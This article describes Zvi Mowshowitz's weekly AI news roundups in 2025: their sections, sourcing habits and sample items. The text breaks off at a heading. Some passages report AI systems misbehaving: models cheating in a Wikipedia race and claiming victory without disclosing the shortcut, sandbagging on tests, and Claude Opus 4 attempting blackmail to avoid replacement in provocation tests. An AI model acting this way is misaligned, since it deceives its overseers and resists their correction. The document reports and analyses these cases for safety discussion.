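# Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly AI roundups in 2025: structure, standing sections and readers

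## What the weekly roundup is, and what AI #100 looked like

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who publishes a long numbered post of AI news and argument every week on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. He signs as Zvi, the name most readers know him by. He first became known as a professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering and entered its Hall of Fame in 2007. He later worked as a trader at Jane Street Capital and ran MetaMed, a medical research firm that closed in 2015. He has a degree in mathematics. He belongs to the rationalist community, a loose movement concerned with clear reasoning. Its members have discussed the dangers of AI for many years on its main forum, LessWrong. On the blog's About page, Zvi calls himself a journalist and says he writes about five posts a week. He also consults for $1,000 an hour.

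### From Covid to AI

Zvi wrote weekly roundups about Covid before he wrote them about AI. His *Covid-19 6/4* (2020) links back to updates of 14 and 29 May, so he was writing roughly weekly by the late spring of 2020. The Covid posts already had some features of the later roundups, including a few paragraphs on the current situation, fixed headings, and news items with his interpretation. Over time he added other subjects. In *Covid 10/13/22* (2022) he announced that the Covid post would cover only Covid, that a second post would cover most other developments, and that topics such as housing would wait for their own posts. Even with those subjects removed, the Covid post was still too long for email.

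By *Covid 2/2/23* (2023), Zvi was wondering when to stop his weekly Covid posts. Microsoft then released a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened users and declared its love to a New York Times reporter. In *Covid 2/16/23* (2023), Zvi half-joked that he would have to switch to weekly AI posts, and everyone who replied took the idea seriously and liked it. AI #1 followed within the week. LessWrong dates it to 21 February 2023 in the list of related posts under *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a collection of Sydney transcripts that Zvi used as raw material. Two days after AI #1, in *Covid 2/23/23* (2023), he ended the weekly Covid posts after three years and said his next subject would be the possibility of AI "destroying all value in the universe".

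The number in its title was the only sign that the first issue would begin a series. Zvi presented *AI #1* as an attempt to round up Sydney and the week's other AI events. He called himself an amateur, left out most technical matter, and warned that working at speed gave him little chance to get experts' notes beforehand. Much of the post was about Bing, but its 20 main headings included "Mundane Utility", "Botpocalypse Soon?" and "They Took Our Jobs!", which all grew into sections that were still running in 2025. Another heading, "In Other AI News This Week", was adapted from "In Other Covid News".

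The rest of the format settled within weeks. *AI #2* began with near-term developments, moved on to long-term questions and the danger from AI, and ended with other news and jokes. By *AI #5*, every heading in the table of contents had a short remark after it, and Zvi was calling the roundup "the weekly post".

Zvi published a roundup on each of the 52 Thursdays of 2025, from AI #97 on 2 January to AI #148 on 25 December. *AI #100* (2025) appeared on 23 January, 702 days after AI #1 and nine days later than a strict weekly schedule would have put it. The series reached its second anniversary on 21 February, the day after AI #104.

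### How an issue is built

A *roundup*, or issue, is one numbered post in this series. It opens with a short introduction to the week's main stories. A table of contents follows, with a joke, a summary or something in between for each heading, and bold type for entries that Zvi considers unusually important. (By early 2026, in *AI #156 Part 2*, he was also using italics for entries that most people could skip.) The items follow, grouped under those headings. He encourages readers to pick the parts they find valuable, and few issues are suited to reading straight through.

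AI #100 opens with seven short paragraphs. Zvi started with r1, a new reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. It had become his first choice for a large share of queries, and he told readers with time for only one story to read about r1. Next was Stargate, a claimed $500 billion of private investment in American AI infrastructure, which he left for a separate post. He also postponed an alignment paper and his view of Deliberative Alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written safety rules, because he lacked time. He then noted that the new Trump administration had repealed President Biden's executive order on AI but left the recent rules on AI chip exports in place. He closed with the growing number of people who predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a few years. The opening of AI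 #91 follows much the same order, with a DeepSeek model first, then smaller product updates, then policy.

Some remarks in the table of contents are more informative than others. "OpenAI funded and had access to most of FrontierMath" summarizes its section's news. "Do not let loose the dogs of war", which follows the heading "Cry Havoc", reverses a line from Shakespeare, and a reader has to open the section to learn that it is about people who discuss AI competition with China in the language of war.

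AI #100 has 25 headings. Seventeen are for *standing sections*, which return under the same name in most issues, and the other eight are for *one-off sections*, each written for a story from that week.

| No. | Heading | Kind | Main matter in AI #100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Language Models Offer Mundane Utility | Standing | Everyday uses that worked |
| 2 | Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility | Standing | Everyday uses that failed |
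| 3 | Huh, Upgrades | Standing | New versions of existing products |
| 4 | Additional Notes on r1 | One-off | Whether r1's written reasoning carries hidden information |
| 5 | Fun With Media Generation | Standing | AI video and images |
| 6 | We Tested Older LLMs and Are Framing It As a Failure | One-off | A history test run on dated models |
| 7 | Deepfaketown and Botpocalypse Soon | Standing | Bots and chatbot companions |
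| 8 | They Took Our Jobs | Standing | Employment and growth |
| 9 | Get Involved | Standing | A course and job openings |
| 10 | Introducing | Standing | A new benchmark and a new Chinese model |
| 11 | We Had a Deal | One-off | OpenAI's undisclosed funding of a mathematics benchmark |
| 12 | In Other AI News | Standing | Venture capital returns, a senators' letter to Sam Altman |
| 13 | Whistling in the Dark | One-off | Claims that AGI is near |
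| 14 | Quiet Speculations | Standing | Rumours about OpenAI, forecasts |
| 15 | Suchir's Last Post | One-off | A draft by the late Suchir Balaji, formerly of OpenAI |
| 16 | Modeling Lower Bound Economic Growth From AI | One-off | An estimate of 3% to 9% higher growth rates |
| 17 | The Quest for Sane Regulations | Standing | The repealed order and the chip export rules |
| 18 | The Week in Audio | Standing | Podcasts and interviews |
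| 19 | Rhetorical Innovation | Standing | How people argue about AI risk |
| 20 | Cry Havoc | One-off | Calls for a race to AGI |
| 21 | Aligning a Smarter Than Human Intelligence is Difficult | Standing | Whether people could control or trust such a system |
| 22 | People Strongly Dislike AI | One-off | Research and surveys on attitudes |
| 23 | People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone | Standing | What to do with time gained by slowing down |
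| 24 | Other People Not As Worried About AI Killing Everyone | Standing | Answers from people who are less worried |
| 25 | The Lighter Side | Standing | Jokes |

"LLM" in the sixth heading stands for large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. *Alignment*, the subject of section 21, means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. Sections 23 and 24 cover *existential risk*, the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently ends human control of the future. AI #100 largely keeps the order of AI #2, with uses of AI at the top, dangers towards the bottom and jokes last, but the general news has moved up to the middle.

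The two kinds of section are not sharply distinct. Zvi opened "Whistling in the Dark" by saying that people shouting about AGI now needed their own section, which sounds as if he planned to use it again. A heading similar to "People Strongly Dislike AI" appeared a year later in *AI #156 Part 2*, "People Really Hate AI".

AI #100 is about 117,000 characters long, or roughly 19,000 words, including a few reader comments. Its sections vary widely in length. "Get Involved" has three brief notices, while "They Took Our Jobs" is around 2,000 words.

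### What an item looks like

Most items quote somebody, often from the social network X, and add a comment, which may be only half a line. A longer comment, in "The Week in Audio", is about a promise by Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle that AI would design a cancer vaccine for each patient and have robots make it within 48 hours. Zvi split the promise into three conditions: the AI must specify a vaccine that works and is safe, robots must be able to make it quickly, and the government must not prevent it. He thought the first two could eventually be met and that regulation was the real obstacle. He then imagined a patient in 2035 who has to fly abroad and pay $100,000 for a vaccine that always works, and wrote that he himself would get on the flight. Like many items in the series, this one is useful because it breaks a problem into parts, though it contains no evidence about vaccines.

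Zvi has room for more detail in one-off sections such as "We Tested Older LLMs". It covers a study in which the best language model scored 46% on questions about world history, a result that one account described as not much better than guessing. Zvi quoted the economist Tyler Cowen, who objected to the age of the model, and the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who pointed out that guessing would score 25%. He then listed the four models the researchers had used, all behind the best then available. He also tried sample questions himself and complained that they were ambiguous. One asked whether leasing existed in a polity called "Funan II" between 540 and 640 CE. The official answer rested on a single inscription about land given to a temple, which he considered thin evidence. His estimate that a well-informed historian would score 60% to 65% is less well supported, because it came from Anthropic's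 chatbot Claude.

"We Had a Deal" comes closest to ordinary reporting. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI built to test AI systems. OpenAI had paid for it, and Epoch's contract required it to keep this secret until about 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced its model o3 and the model's high score on the test. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying. Epoch gave Zvi a statement with the details. OpenAI had received around 200 of the 300 problems by early December. It would own all 300, but for 50 of the remaining problems it would see only the questions, not the solutions, so that Epoch could run a fairer check. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

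Critics in the section argue that OpenAI could gain from the problems without training on them, by using the scores to steer its research. But Daniel Litt, who wrote one of the problems, did not feel misled. Zvi guessed that OpenAI had no particular scheme, that it treated all its data suppliers this way, and that Epoch had not bargained hard enough.

### Quotations, checking and corrections

According to the About page as of May 2026, Zvi marks cuts in quotations with an ellipsis and sometimes uses square brackets for a paraphrase that restores lost context. He usually doesn't mark corrected typos and capitals, moved paragraph breaks, or passages turned into numbered lists. He advises readers to check the original where it matters. This is sound advice, because a quotation in the roundup is good evidence of what a person argued but not of their exact words. In AI #100, he quoted an advertisement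 by the head of Scale AI, cut its five recommendations, and summarized them himself further down, so the wording of those five points is his rather than the company's.

He also writes that he cannot check every fact, because he works fast, verification is costly and he wants to keep the blog free. Instead, he flags claims he doubts. On a paper that claimed to read personality from photographs of faces, he reported that his source was unimpressed with the study and that he was too busy to look into it himself. These warnings are useful, but the lack of one is weak evidence that an item is accurate. AI #100 also has an item on "heaven banning", in which a website moves trolls to a false copy of itself full of admiring bots. Zvi reported that this had come to Reddit. A reader commented that the X user behind the linked post had apparently made it up, but the web version still has the item, with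 no warning.

Small slips are common. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind appears once as Denis, and Mira Murati as Mutari. A more serious problem is that quoted people can contradict facts given a few paragraphs earlier. In the FrontierMath section, one critic says OpenAI had all the data from the beginning, which conflicts with Epoch's figure of 200 problems out of 300, and Zvi did not point this out. He also uses chatbots as sources. When he wanted to know how much better pricing of financial assets might raise economic growth, he asked four of them, got answers from about 0.2% a year to 2% or more, and leaned towards the low end. He does name the chatbots, so readers can discount the numbers.

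Zvi sometimes leaves things out for reasons readers cannot see. He lets sources declare a remark off the record after they have made it, which most journalists do not, and he tries to honour requests from people who do not want to appear in his posts at all. The absence of a person or an event from the roundup is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened.

Zvi makes corrections in the online version, so subscribers who read the email don't see them unless the error is important enough for a notice in a later post. AI #100 has one visible correction, a note before an item on the venture capital firm a16z explaining that the original source had overstated how poor the firm's returns were. Zvi softened the claim but still called the returns extremely disappointing.

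Copies on other sites can lag behind Substack, the blog's main host. A note on the LessWrong copy of *AI #1* warned that edits were still going in and that Substack had the newest text. A reader there pointed out that Zvi had described a request to Sydney as a translation from Russian when it was a translation from English into Ukrainian. The Substack version still has the words "from Russian", but now has a remark in brackets that the text was Ukrainian. An archived WordPress copy has "from Russian" without the remark.

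## The sections on using AI, new products and everyday harms

The first half of a typical issue is about AI as people already use it. Zvi calls what they gain *mundane utility*, the practical usefulness of present AI systems, as distinct from their long-run effects. In *AI #25* (2023), for example, Alice Maz gets mundane utility from GPT by using it for everyday tasks, coding and learning a foreign language. Another item compares business ideas from a chatbot with those from a crowd of people. The chatbot's ideas were about as good on average, but fewer were outstanding, and Zvi doubted that this was especially useful.

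### The opening pair

In 2025 the first heading was usually "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility", which covered uses that worked. The next, "Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility", covered failures, disappointments and complaints. Many items under the first heading are verb phrases that complete it, such as "Diagnose your child's teeth problems" in *AI #102*. In the same issue, Zvi recommended AI to historians for generating interpretations and analysing documents.

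AI #100 has a wide range of these uses. After the California wildfires, a homeowner had chatbots check every legal document from the insurance company before signing it, and complained that the insurer's fast digital payment came with a waiver of the right to sue. Zvi wrote that AI could save hundreds of hours on such paperwork, a figure that is not in the post he quoted. A chatbot correctly told a person with rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle, to go to hospital. Students on a programming course dictated their instructions to the computer and rarely typed. Zvi could not imagine wanting to work that way.

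These are anecdotes about successes, so they are good evidence that a use is possible but not of how often it works. Some items have stronger support. In *AI #111*, Zvi cited research in *Nature* on AMIE, an AI system for medical diagnosis, as the latest sign that such systems outperform doctors, including doctors who have the AI's help. He compared a doctor who overrules the system to a person who overrules a chess program and, on average, chooses a worse move.

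The "Offer" section also includes tools that people wish existed. In AI #100 the writer Patrick McKenzie asked for one that would suggest, below every incoming message, who else needed to see it. His example was a building contractor who heard in the morning that a subcontractor had postponed a visit, but told the waiting homeowner only when asked. McKenzie also saw why companies might fear such a tool. If it suggested that an employment lawyer should read an email about hiring plans, a careful employee would immediately start recording who knew what and when, even if the suggestion was wrong. Zvi thought email programs should already be suggesting next steps like this.

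The best reason for giving failures their own heading comes from Zvi's comment on Apple's AI summaries of news notifications, which the company had paused in a test version of its phone software. One user, Olivia Moore, put the summaries at 70% accurate and 30% "dead wrong". Zvi replied that summaries are worse than useless below the threshold where people can rely on them. He treated Moore's impression as an error rate, but his argument doesn't depend on the exact number, and it applies to many products. A tool that usually works can produce a long list of success stories and still take up more of its users' time than it saves, so readers need to see the failures too.

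In *AI #108*, Zvi applied the same reasoning to Manus, an AI agent that can operate a web browser. The journalist Kelsey Piper had tried it and found it close to usable. Zvi concluded that an agent below a certain level of reliability is more trouble than doing the task yourself. He had found the same with Operator, OpenAI's rival agent, though he guessed that it was already worth using on some tasks for people who took the time to learn it. Manus is the only item under "Don't Offer" in that issue, so the two headings do not always get equal space, even though they rank equally.

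"Don't Offer" also covers broader doubts about AI progress. In AI #111, a writer called LC, whose company used AI to find security vulnerabilities, argued that recent progress felt mostly fake. Other founders had told LC that one new model after another scored well on benchmarks but was mediocre at their own work. For LC's purposes, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 had been a big leap, and nothing since had been more than a small improvement. Zvi accepted that this was true of some kinds of task, but answered that models were clearly improving in general, that Sonnet 3.5 was not very old, and that LC had not yet tried Google's new Gemini 2.5 Pro. LC's evidence is informal, but it comes from people with a financial stake in how well the models worked, and high benchmark scores do not refute it.

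### Products, tests and choices

"Huh, Upgrades" covers changes to existing products, and "Introducing" covers new ones. In AI #111 the upgrades included a better model for Google's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes a report. Google's version allowed ten times as many requests as OpenAI's at a much lower price. Anthropic also added a subscription, starting at $100 a month, for people who wanted to use Claude more. "Introducing" can also include things other than products. Its entry that week was Generative Reward Modeling, a method that DeepSeek had proposed.

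Zvi does not strictly separate "Introducing" from "Huh, Upgrades". In AI #100 he put GPT-4b under "Huh, Upgrades", although it was a new OpenAI model, built to find proteins that turn ordinary cells into stem cells. AI #108 has no "Introducing" section, and Baidu's new models, Ernie 4.5 and x1, are listed among the upgrades. Because of Baidu's record, Zvi doubted its claim that x1 matched DeepSeek's r1 at half the price.

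"On Your Marks" covers benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems, and "Choose Your Fighter" is about which system to use. In a typical benchmark item, from AI #108, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in its reasoning mode became the first model to play noughts and crosses using only valid and optimal moves, at a cost of 20 cents a game. The testers expected an OpenAI model to do equally well but did not test it because they did not want to spend $50.

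Under "Choose Your Fighter" in *AI #106*, on 6 March, Zvi said he was mostly using Deep Research, the search tool Perplexity, GPT-4.5 and Sonnet 3.7, and occasionally Grok 3 for current posts on X. Five weeks later, in *AI #111*, he said he would keep paying OpenAI $200 a month to get new products first, but that most people would do better with $20 subscriptions to Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The same section includes a warning from the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who was impressed with Gemini but got a recipe for potato bacon soup when he asked it to analyse policy documents.

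Zvi often argued that a high score on Arena, a public ranking based on which of two answers users prefer, did not always make a model a good choice. In AI #111 Wildeford argued that companies were gaming the ranking and that ordinary users could no longer judge advanced models. Zvi agreed, writing that several models now gave good enough answers to most questions, so votes depended on which answer flattered the user, sounded clever or seemed complete. He expected pure intelligence to matter less over time in people's choice of a chatbot, but not in their choice of an agent.

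One of the spring's more striking benchmark results appeared under "Choose Your Fighter" in AI #108. Zvi reported that OpenAI's o3-mini had scored 32% on FrontierMath when OpenAI ran the test and 11% when Epoch AI did. OpenAI had secretly paid for the benchmark. He also noted that OpenAI's scores were suspiciously high on the hardest problems relative to the easy ones. Differences in how the two organisations ran the test could explain some of the gap, but anyone choosing a model based on OpenAI's figure had reason to be careful.

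### Fakes, jobs and other news

"Deepfaketown and Botpocalypse Soon", the main section on everyday harms, covers faked images and voices, scams, automated accounts, and people's attachments to chatbots. In AI #108 Zvi asked why sophisticated AI scams had not arrived. Nobody could give him a concrete example that was not old and well known. His wife's business was getting more phishing messages, but they were crude and not personalised. He suggested that people who fall for scams may already fall for simple ones, which would leave criminals little reason to improve. The lack of known examples is weak evidence about scams that nobody notices.

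"Fun With Media Generation" covers AI images, video and sound, usually as entertainment. AI #100 included videos of people riding hoverboards, which the business professor Ethan Mollick had made quickly and cheaply. Zvi said they looked like green-screen work, but he thought AI video was already likely to be quite good if it lasted only nine seconds and did not have to match particular details. In AI #111 the heading became "Fun With Image Generation".

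The same technology can appear under two headings in one week. In AI #108, users of Gemini's new image tools had found that it would remove watermarks on request. Zvi covered this under "Fun With Media Generation" and again under "Copyright Confrontation", the section on AI and ownership. Critics of the alarm pointed out that Adobe's software had been able to do this since 2010. Zvi answered that ease matters, because far more people will do something when it takes one line of text than when it is awkward.

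"They Took Our Jobs" covers more than employment. Its entry in AI #111 was about AI in education and how Google's AI was reducing traffic to other websites. "Get Involved" lists jobs, courses and grants. In AI #108 it included a job at Anthropic building product demonstrations for policymakers, with a salary of $260,000 to $285,000, which Zvi considered a very good idea for the right person. He was more guarded about a call from the funder Open Philanthropy for better tests of AI capabilities, because it was unclear whom such tests would help most.

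"In Other AI News" covers news that doesn't fit in the other sections. In AI #108, it included the news that William Fedus, a vice-president at OpenAI, was leaving to work on AI for science, and a survey in which only 53% of people were confident that ChatGPT was not sentient. Zvi took this mainly as a sign of confusion, since the respondents also expected superintelligence to arrive before human-level AI. Investment sometimes has its own section, "Show Me the Money".

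### How regular the headings are

AI #100 (23 January 2025), AI #108 (20 March) and AI #111 (10 April) give a rough count.

| Heading | 23 January | 20 March | 10 April | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language Models Offer Mundane Utility | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Huh, Upgrades | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Fun With Media Generation | Yes | Yes | As "Image Generation" | 3 |
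| Deepfaketown and Botpocalypse Soon | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Get Involved | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| In Other AI News | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| On Your Marks | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Choose Your Fighter | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Copyright Confrontation | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| They Took Our Jobs | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Introducing | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Show Me the Money | No | No | Yes | 1 |

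Three issues are too few to establish a trend, and one missing heading means little. "They Took Our Jobs" was absent on 20 March but returned three weeks later. "On Your Marks" was absent in January 2025 but was still running a year later in *AI #153*, where it covered a new Epoch AI benchmark of open mathematical problems. The opening pair of sections seems to be the most stable, and *AI #125* still listed "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" first in its contents in July.

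### Items that fit more than one heading

When a roundup lacks one of the usual sections, Zvi puts that section's material elsewhere. AI #100 had no "On Your Marks", so Humanity's Last Exam, a new benchmark, went under "Introducing". The study of older models and world history was also a benchmark story, and it would have fitted under "Don't Offer" because it reported a failure. Zvi gave it its own heading because he objected to people presenting a test of outdated models as a verdict on AI.

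A similar complaint in April did not get its own heading. Google had introduced CURIE, a test of scientific reasoning over long documents, with Gemini 2.0 Flash and the year-old Claude 3 Opus as its top models. Zvi mocked the choice in a few lines under "On Your Marks" in AI #111. The economists Robin Hanson and Tyler Cowen had disagreed publicly about the history study, but there was no such argument about CURIE. Whether an item gets a one-off heading therefore seems to depend on how much dispute there is as well as on the subject.

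Apple's paused news summaries are another borderline case. Apple had changed an existing product, which would normally suggest "Huh, Upgrades", and false news summaries are an everyday harm, but Zvi chose "Don't Offer". When OpenAI cut some subscribers from 50 GPT-4.5 messages a week to 20, however, he listed the change under "Huh, Upgrades" in AI #111 and called it a downgrade. He probably treated the two differently because Apple's feature did not work well enough, whereas OpenAI only gave customers less of a model that worked as before.

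The oddest placement is in AI #108, which puts a race between four AI systems under "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility", although nobody gained anything practical from it and two of the systems cheated. They raced through Wikipedia from the article on the Norwegian Sea to the one on karaoke. GPT-4.5 clicked through 47 pages and ran out of time, and OpenAI's browser agent accidentally minimised the browser and could not recover. o1 restarted the game by mistake, saw a link to the karaoke page and declared victory without mentioning the shortcut. Sonnet 3.7 reached the page by altering the web address.

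### Why usefulness comes first

On the blog's About page, Zvi says he begins with usefulness, moves on to everyday harms and benefits and the week's new products, and also covers catastrophic and existential risk. He hopes readers will stay for the coverage of risk, which he considers important. Starting with usefulness is sensible, because people who would never subscribe to a weekly post about human extinction may come for advice on chatbots and read further. Readers also see what AI systems did that week before they reach arguments about what such systems might do later.

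The objection is that Zvi puts what he thinks matters most near the end. In AI #100 the two sections on AI killing everyone come just before the closing jokes, so a reader who gives up early will have seen mainly tips, product news and posts from X. Under *AI #121 Part 1* one LessWrong reader wrote that they mostly skipped the roundups because so much of the news was "random tweets", and another wanted more statistics and technical reports. A third defended skimming the roundups as one might skim research papers, even if only 1% of the text holds one's attention, though that defence works only for people who skim as far as the later sections.

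The objection is weaker than the order of headings suggests, because warnings about AI also appear near the top. The "Don't Offer" section of AI #111 discussed a theory that a chatbot had designed President Trump's tariffs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, agreed that present models were too stupid to have planned the damage, but warned that this might no longer be true in six months. Zvi added that the stupidity of AI almost always protects people only in the short term. In the next section, on upgrades, he complained that Google had released Gemini 2.5 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests.

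Zvi also changes the order when he thinks a story is urgent enough. AI #111 opens with tariffs and the sale of AI chips to China, ahead of mundane utility. He wrote that he was putting these subjects at the top "again this week" and hoped not to have to repeat it. This suggests that he, too, expects the first section to get the most attention. Splitting an issue also lets later subjects lead a post. AI #132 Part 2 opens with forecasts and regulation, though a reader interested only in using AI could skip it.

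Mowshowitz regularly bolds important sections in the table of contents, so readers can jump straight to one near the end while the sections keep their familiar order. The bolding doesn't help readers who skip the table of contents and start with the first item.

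## The sections on regulation, public argument and alignment

Most of the second half of an issue is about more powerful AI and what people should do about it. Of the three central standing sections, "The Quest for Sane Regulations" covers laws and other government action, "Rhetorical Innovation" covers how people argue about AI risk, and "Aligning a Smarter Than Human Intelligence is Difficult" covers research and plans for alignment.

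AI #100 illustrates how the three sections differ, because all of them discussed the safety testing of AI models. Under the regulation heading, Zvi covered the repeal of President Biden's executive order, which had told AI companies to test new models and share the results with the government. Under "Rhetorical Innovation" he summarized an argument by the campaigner Holly Elmore that such tests currently do harm. In her view, the public hears how capable a model is, the developer suffers no consequences, and anyone who raises concerns looks alarmist. Zvi disagreed but thought the argument was reasonable to make. Under the alignment heading he discussed *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

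All three names express a view. Zvi's use of "sane" implies that good regulation is possible and that much of what governments propose is not good. *AI #91* (2024) added a second section called "The Quest for Insane Regulations", about a US commission on China that wanted a race. "Rhetorical Innovation" implies that the existing ways of explaining AI risk don't work well enough. The alignment heading is a complete sentence, and readers who expect alignment to be easy will disagree with it. The first two headings were already in *AI #27* (2023), and all three were in *AI #64* (2024), with "Regulation" in the singular.

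### Laws and government action

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. Three days later he issued another, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which effectively ended the testing requirements, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. AI #100 came out the same day as the new order, so it covers the repeal but not that order.

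Zvi cared most about a rule that required developers to report to the government when they used more than a certain amount of computing power. Revoking an order does not automatically cancel rules that agencies have already made under it, but he had seen several claims that this rule would not survive. He wrote that state action would become much more necessary if the rule disappeared. This helps explain his alarm a few months later, when Congress considered stopping the states from acting.

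In the same section, Zvi discussed whether the administration had used ChatGPT to write its new orders. A pseudonymous X user, Cremieux, said it had, and the journalist Mark Joseph Stern called the legal work "poor, slipshod". Zvi thought the errors sounded stupid, but he did not know how many to expect in so many orders, and he presumed the orders would have been worse without ChatGPT. In his table of contents he stated as fact that the orders "used ChatGPT", but in the section he wrote only that they seemed to.

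The largest regulation story of the summer was a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local laws specific to AI. Senator Ted Cruz and others tried to pass it as part of the "Big Beautiful Bill", President Trump's budget bill. In *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a companion post of 1 July, Zvi wrote that most people had expected the proposal to fail under a Senate rule that keeps non-budget matters out of such bills. He thought its sponsors were probably gauging support for a later attempt. But the proposal survived the rule, and for a while it looked as if it might pass.

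Supporters then tried a compromise, a five-year moratorium with more restrictions. It failed, reportedly because Senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew her support. *Senate Strikes Potential AI Moratorium*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes her as saying that Congress could not block states from protecting their citizens until it passed its own protections, such as the Kids Online Safety Act. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

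In *AI #123*, on 3 July, Zvi wrote that the moratorium had come "dangerously close to passing". The Senate rejected it 99 to 1, but only after the compromise had collapsed, when few senators had much reason to defend the proposal. The margin is therefore poor evidence of how many would have accepted the five-year version. Zvi's judgement depends on the negotiations before the vote, which are harder for an outsider to check.

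Mowshowitz called the moratorium "insane", but its supporters had a serious argument. *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, counted over 1,000 state AI bills that year and complained that legislators were rushing to pass bad ones. *AI Regulation and Federalism*, from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, reports a related worry: because California's market is so large, its rules bind people in other states, who have no vote there.

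One reader made much the same point under the LessWrong copy of *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*. Another replied, citing Zvi's post, that Congress could pass national rules, so it made no sense to stop the states from regulating AI while it declined to. This is a good answer to a moratorium with no federal law behind it, but it would be much weaker against a ban that came with national rules.

Zvi made the same distinction when the idea returned in the autumn. In *AI #143*, on 20 November, he described what looked like an all-out White House push to override state AI laws, and complained that it came without a substantive federal framework. Two weeks later, in *AI #145*, he reported that the attempt to include the override in the annual defence bill appeared dead. He expected another attempt soon.

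In *AI #136*, from 2 October, Zvi welcomed California's SB 53, which deals with the safety practices of leading AI developers. Governor Gavin Newsom had signed it, and Zvi thanked him for "at least some amount of reasonable AI regulation". The moratorium would have threatened state laws like this one.

Some issues also have a section called "Chip City", on AI chips and export controls. AI #100 had no such section, so Zvi covered the Biden administration's chip export rules under regulation. He wrote that Nvidia had projected no substantive effect on its profits in its official financial statement. A LessWrong reader doubted this, arguing that the form Nvidia had filed did not require it to report the size of the effect, and that filing at all suggested the rules mattered.

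### How people argue about risk

"Rhetorical Innovation" in AI #100 opened with a warning from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that AI could threaten civilization if it got out of control or people misused it. Hassabis wanted more caution and coordination among developers. Zvi remarked that the world was definitely not doing this.

A more useful item was Eliezer Yudkowsky's definition of an "alignment victory" as a case in which AI systems could do some kind of damage but don't, either because they are aligned or because good systems defeat bad ones. He thought there had been none so far. One person guessed that fewer than ten extra people would have died if developers had never trained their models to be safe. Another thought there might have been at least one more injury or death in an attack if Claude had been willing to explain how to build bombs. The definition separates two explanations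 for the lack of disasters, that developers have aligned present systems well and that these systems are too weak to do much harm. Only the first is reassuring about stronger systems. Zvi wondered whether OpenAI's o3 might be powerful enough for the difference to matter.

The section also includes items that are hard to categorize. In AI #100, Yudkowsky asked where to send a 55-year-old retiree who had spent a week talking to chatbots for 20 hours a day and had become very worried about his discoveries. ChatGPT told the man that Yudkowsky was "avoidant" and that he should try the investor Vinod Khosla next. This item could have gone under "Deepfaketown and Botpocalypse Soon", with the other everyday harms. Zvi said he could often change such people's minds if he had the time, but that there would be far too many of them.

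In the second half of the year, Zvi gave some of the biggest public arguments their own posts. In *AI #134* (18 September), he called the week "book week", after the publication of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He had collected other people's reviews the day before and planned to publish his own the day after. In *AI #139* (23 October), he introduced a new Statement on Superintelligence, which opposed building superintelligence under anything like present conditions. He said he had signed it and promised to cover the objections and the answers to them the next day.

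Arguments about risk also come up in "The Week in Audio", which lists podcasts and interviews. In AI #100, Larry Ellison of Oracle predicted that citizens would behave well because AI would watch recordings of everything and report any problems. Zvi, who had disliked having cameras everywhere even when a human had to check them, was struck by how little this seemed to trouble Ellison.

### Research and plans for alignment

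The alignment section mixes technical work with broader questions about what developers should aim for. In AI #100, it began with one of the broader questions. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, compared controlling a superintelligence to binding a demon, which waits for one mistake in the spell, and suggested summoning an angel and letting it be free. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that anyone doing this had better be very confident that the alignment was real. Zvi agreed with Roon that a system granting wishes literally would be dangerous. But he argued that people who set an AI free give up control by definition, so they have only one chance to get everything right, including how several free AIs would compete with each other.

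In the most technical item, Joshua Clymer, another safety researcher, listed ways for a developer to argue that a model was not sandbagging. The developer could show that the model cannot work out the strategy, that its scores rise smoothly as models get larger, or that further training has removed the behaviour. Zvi objected to the last of these, writing that training until the visible problem disappears is "exactly how you get everyone killed". He wrote that a developer who catches a model sandbagging should stop until it knows how this happened, and should not go on with that model.

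Clymer's argument holds only if any sandbagging in the test also occurs in the training examples, where the developer can correct it. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a developer could ever know that this is the case. Zvi's position is safer if models can hide some of their sandbagging, but it could be very expensive, because a company would have to abandon a model over a fault that further training might have fixed.

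In May the main alignment story was about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It could report a user's highly unethical actions to the authorities, or try to blackmail developers who planned to replace it, in tests designed to provoke such behaviour. This upset many people. In *AI #118*, on 29 May, Zvi wrote that it was good to know about this, and that people had quickly got similar behaviour from ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Looking for such behaviour in only one company's model would make that model seem unusually dangerous.

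In *AI #144*, on 27 November, Zvi postponed covering an Anthropic paper on preventing *emergent misalignment* because it deserved his full attention. Emergent misalignment means that a model trained to do one bad thing starts to behave badly in many other ways. In *AI #111*, in April, he noted that he also owed readers posts on Google DeepMind's safety plan and Anthropic's interpretability research. The alignment section is therefore an incomplete guide to the year's research, with some major papers missing.

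### The worried and the less worried

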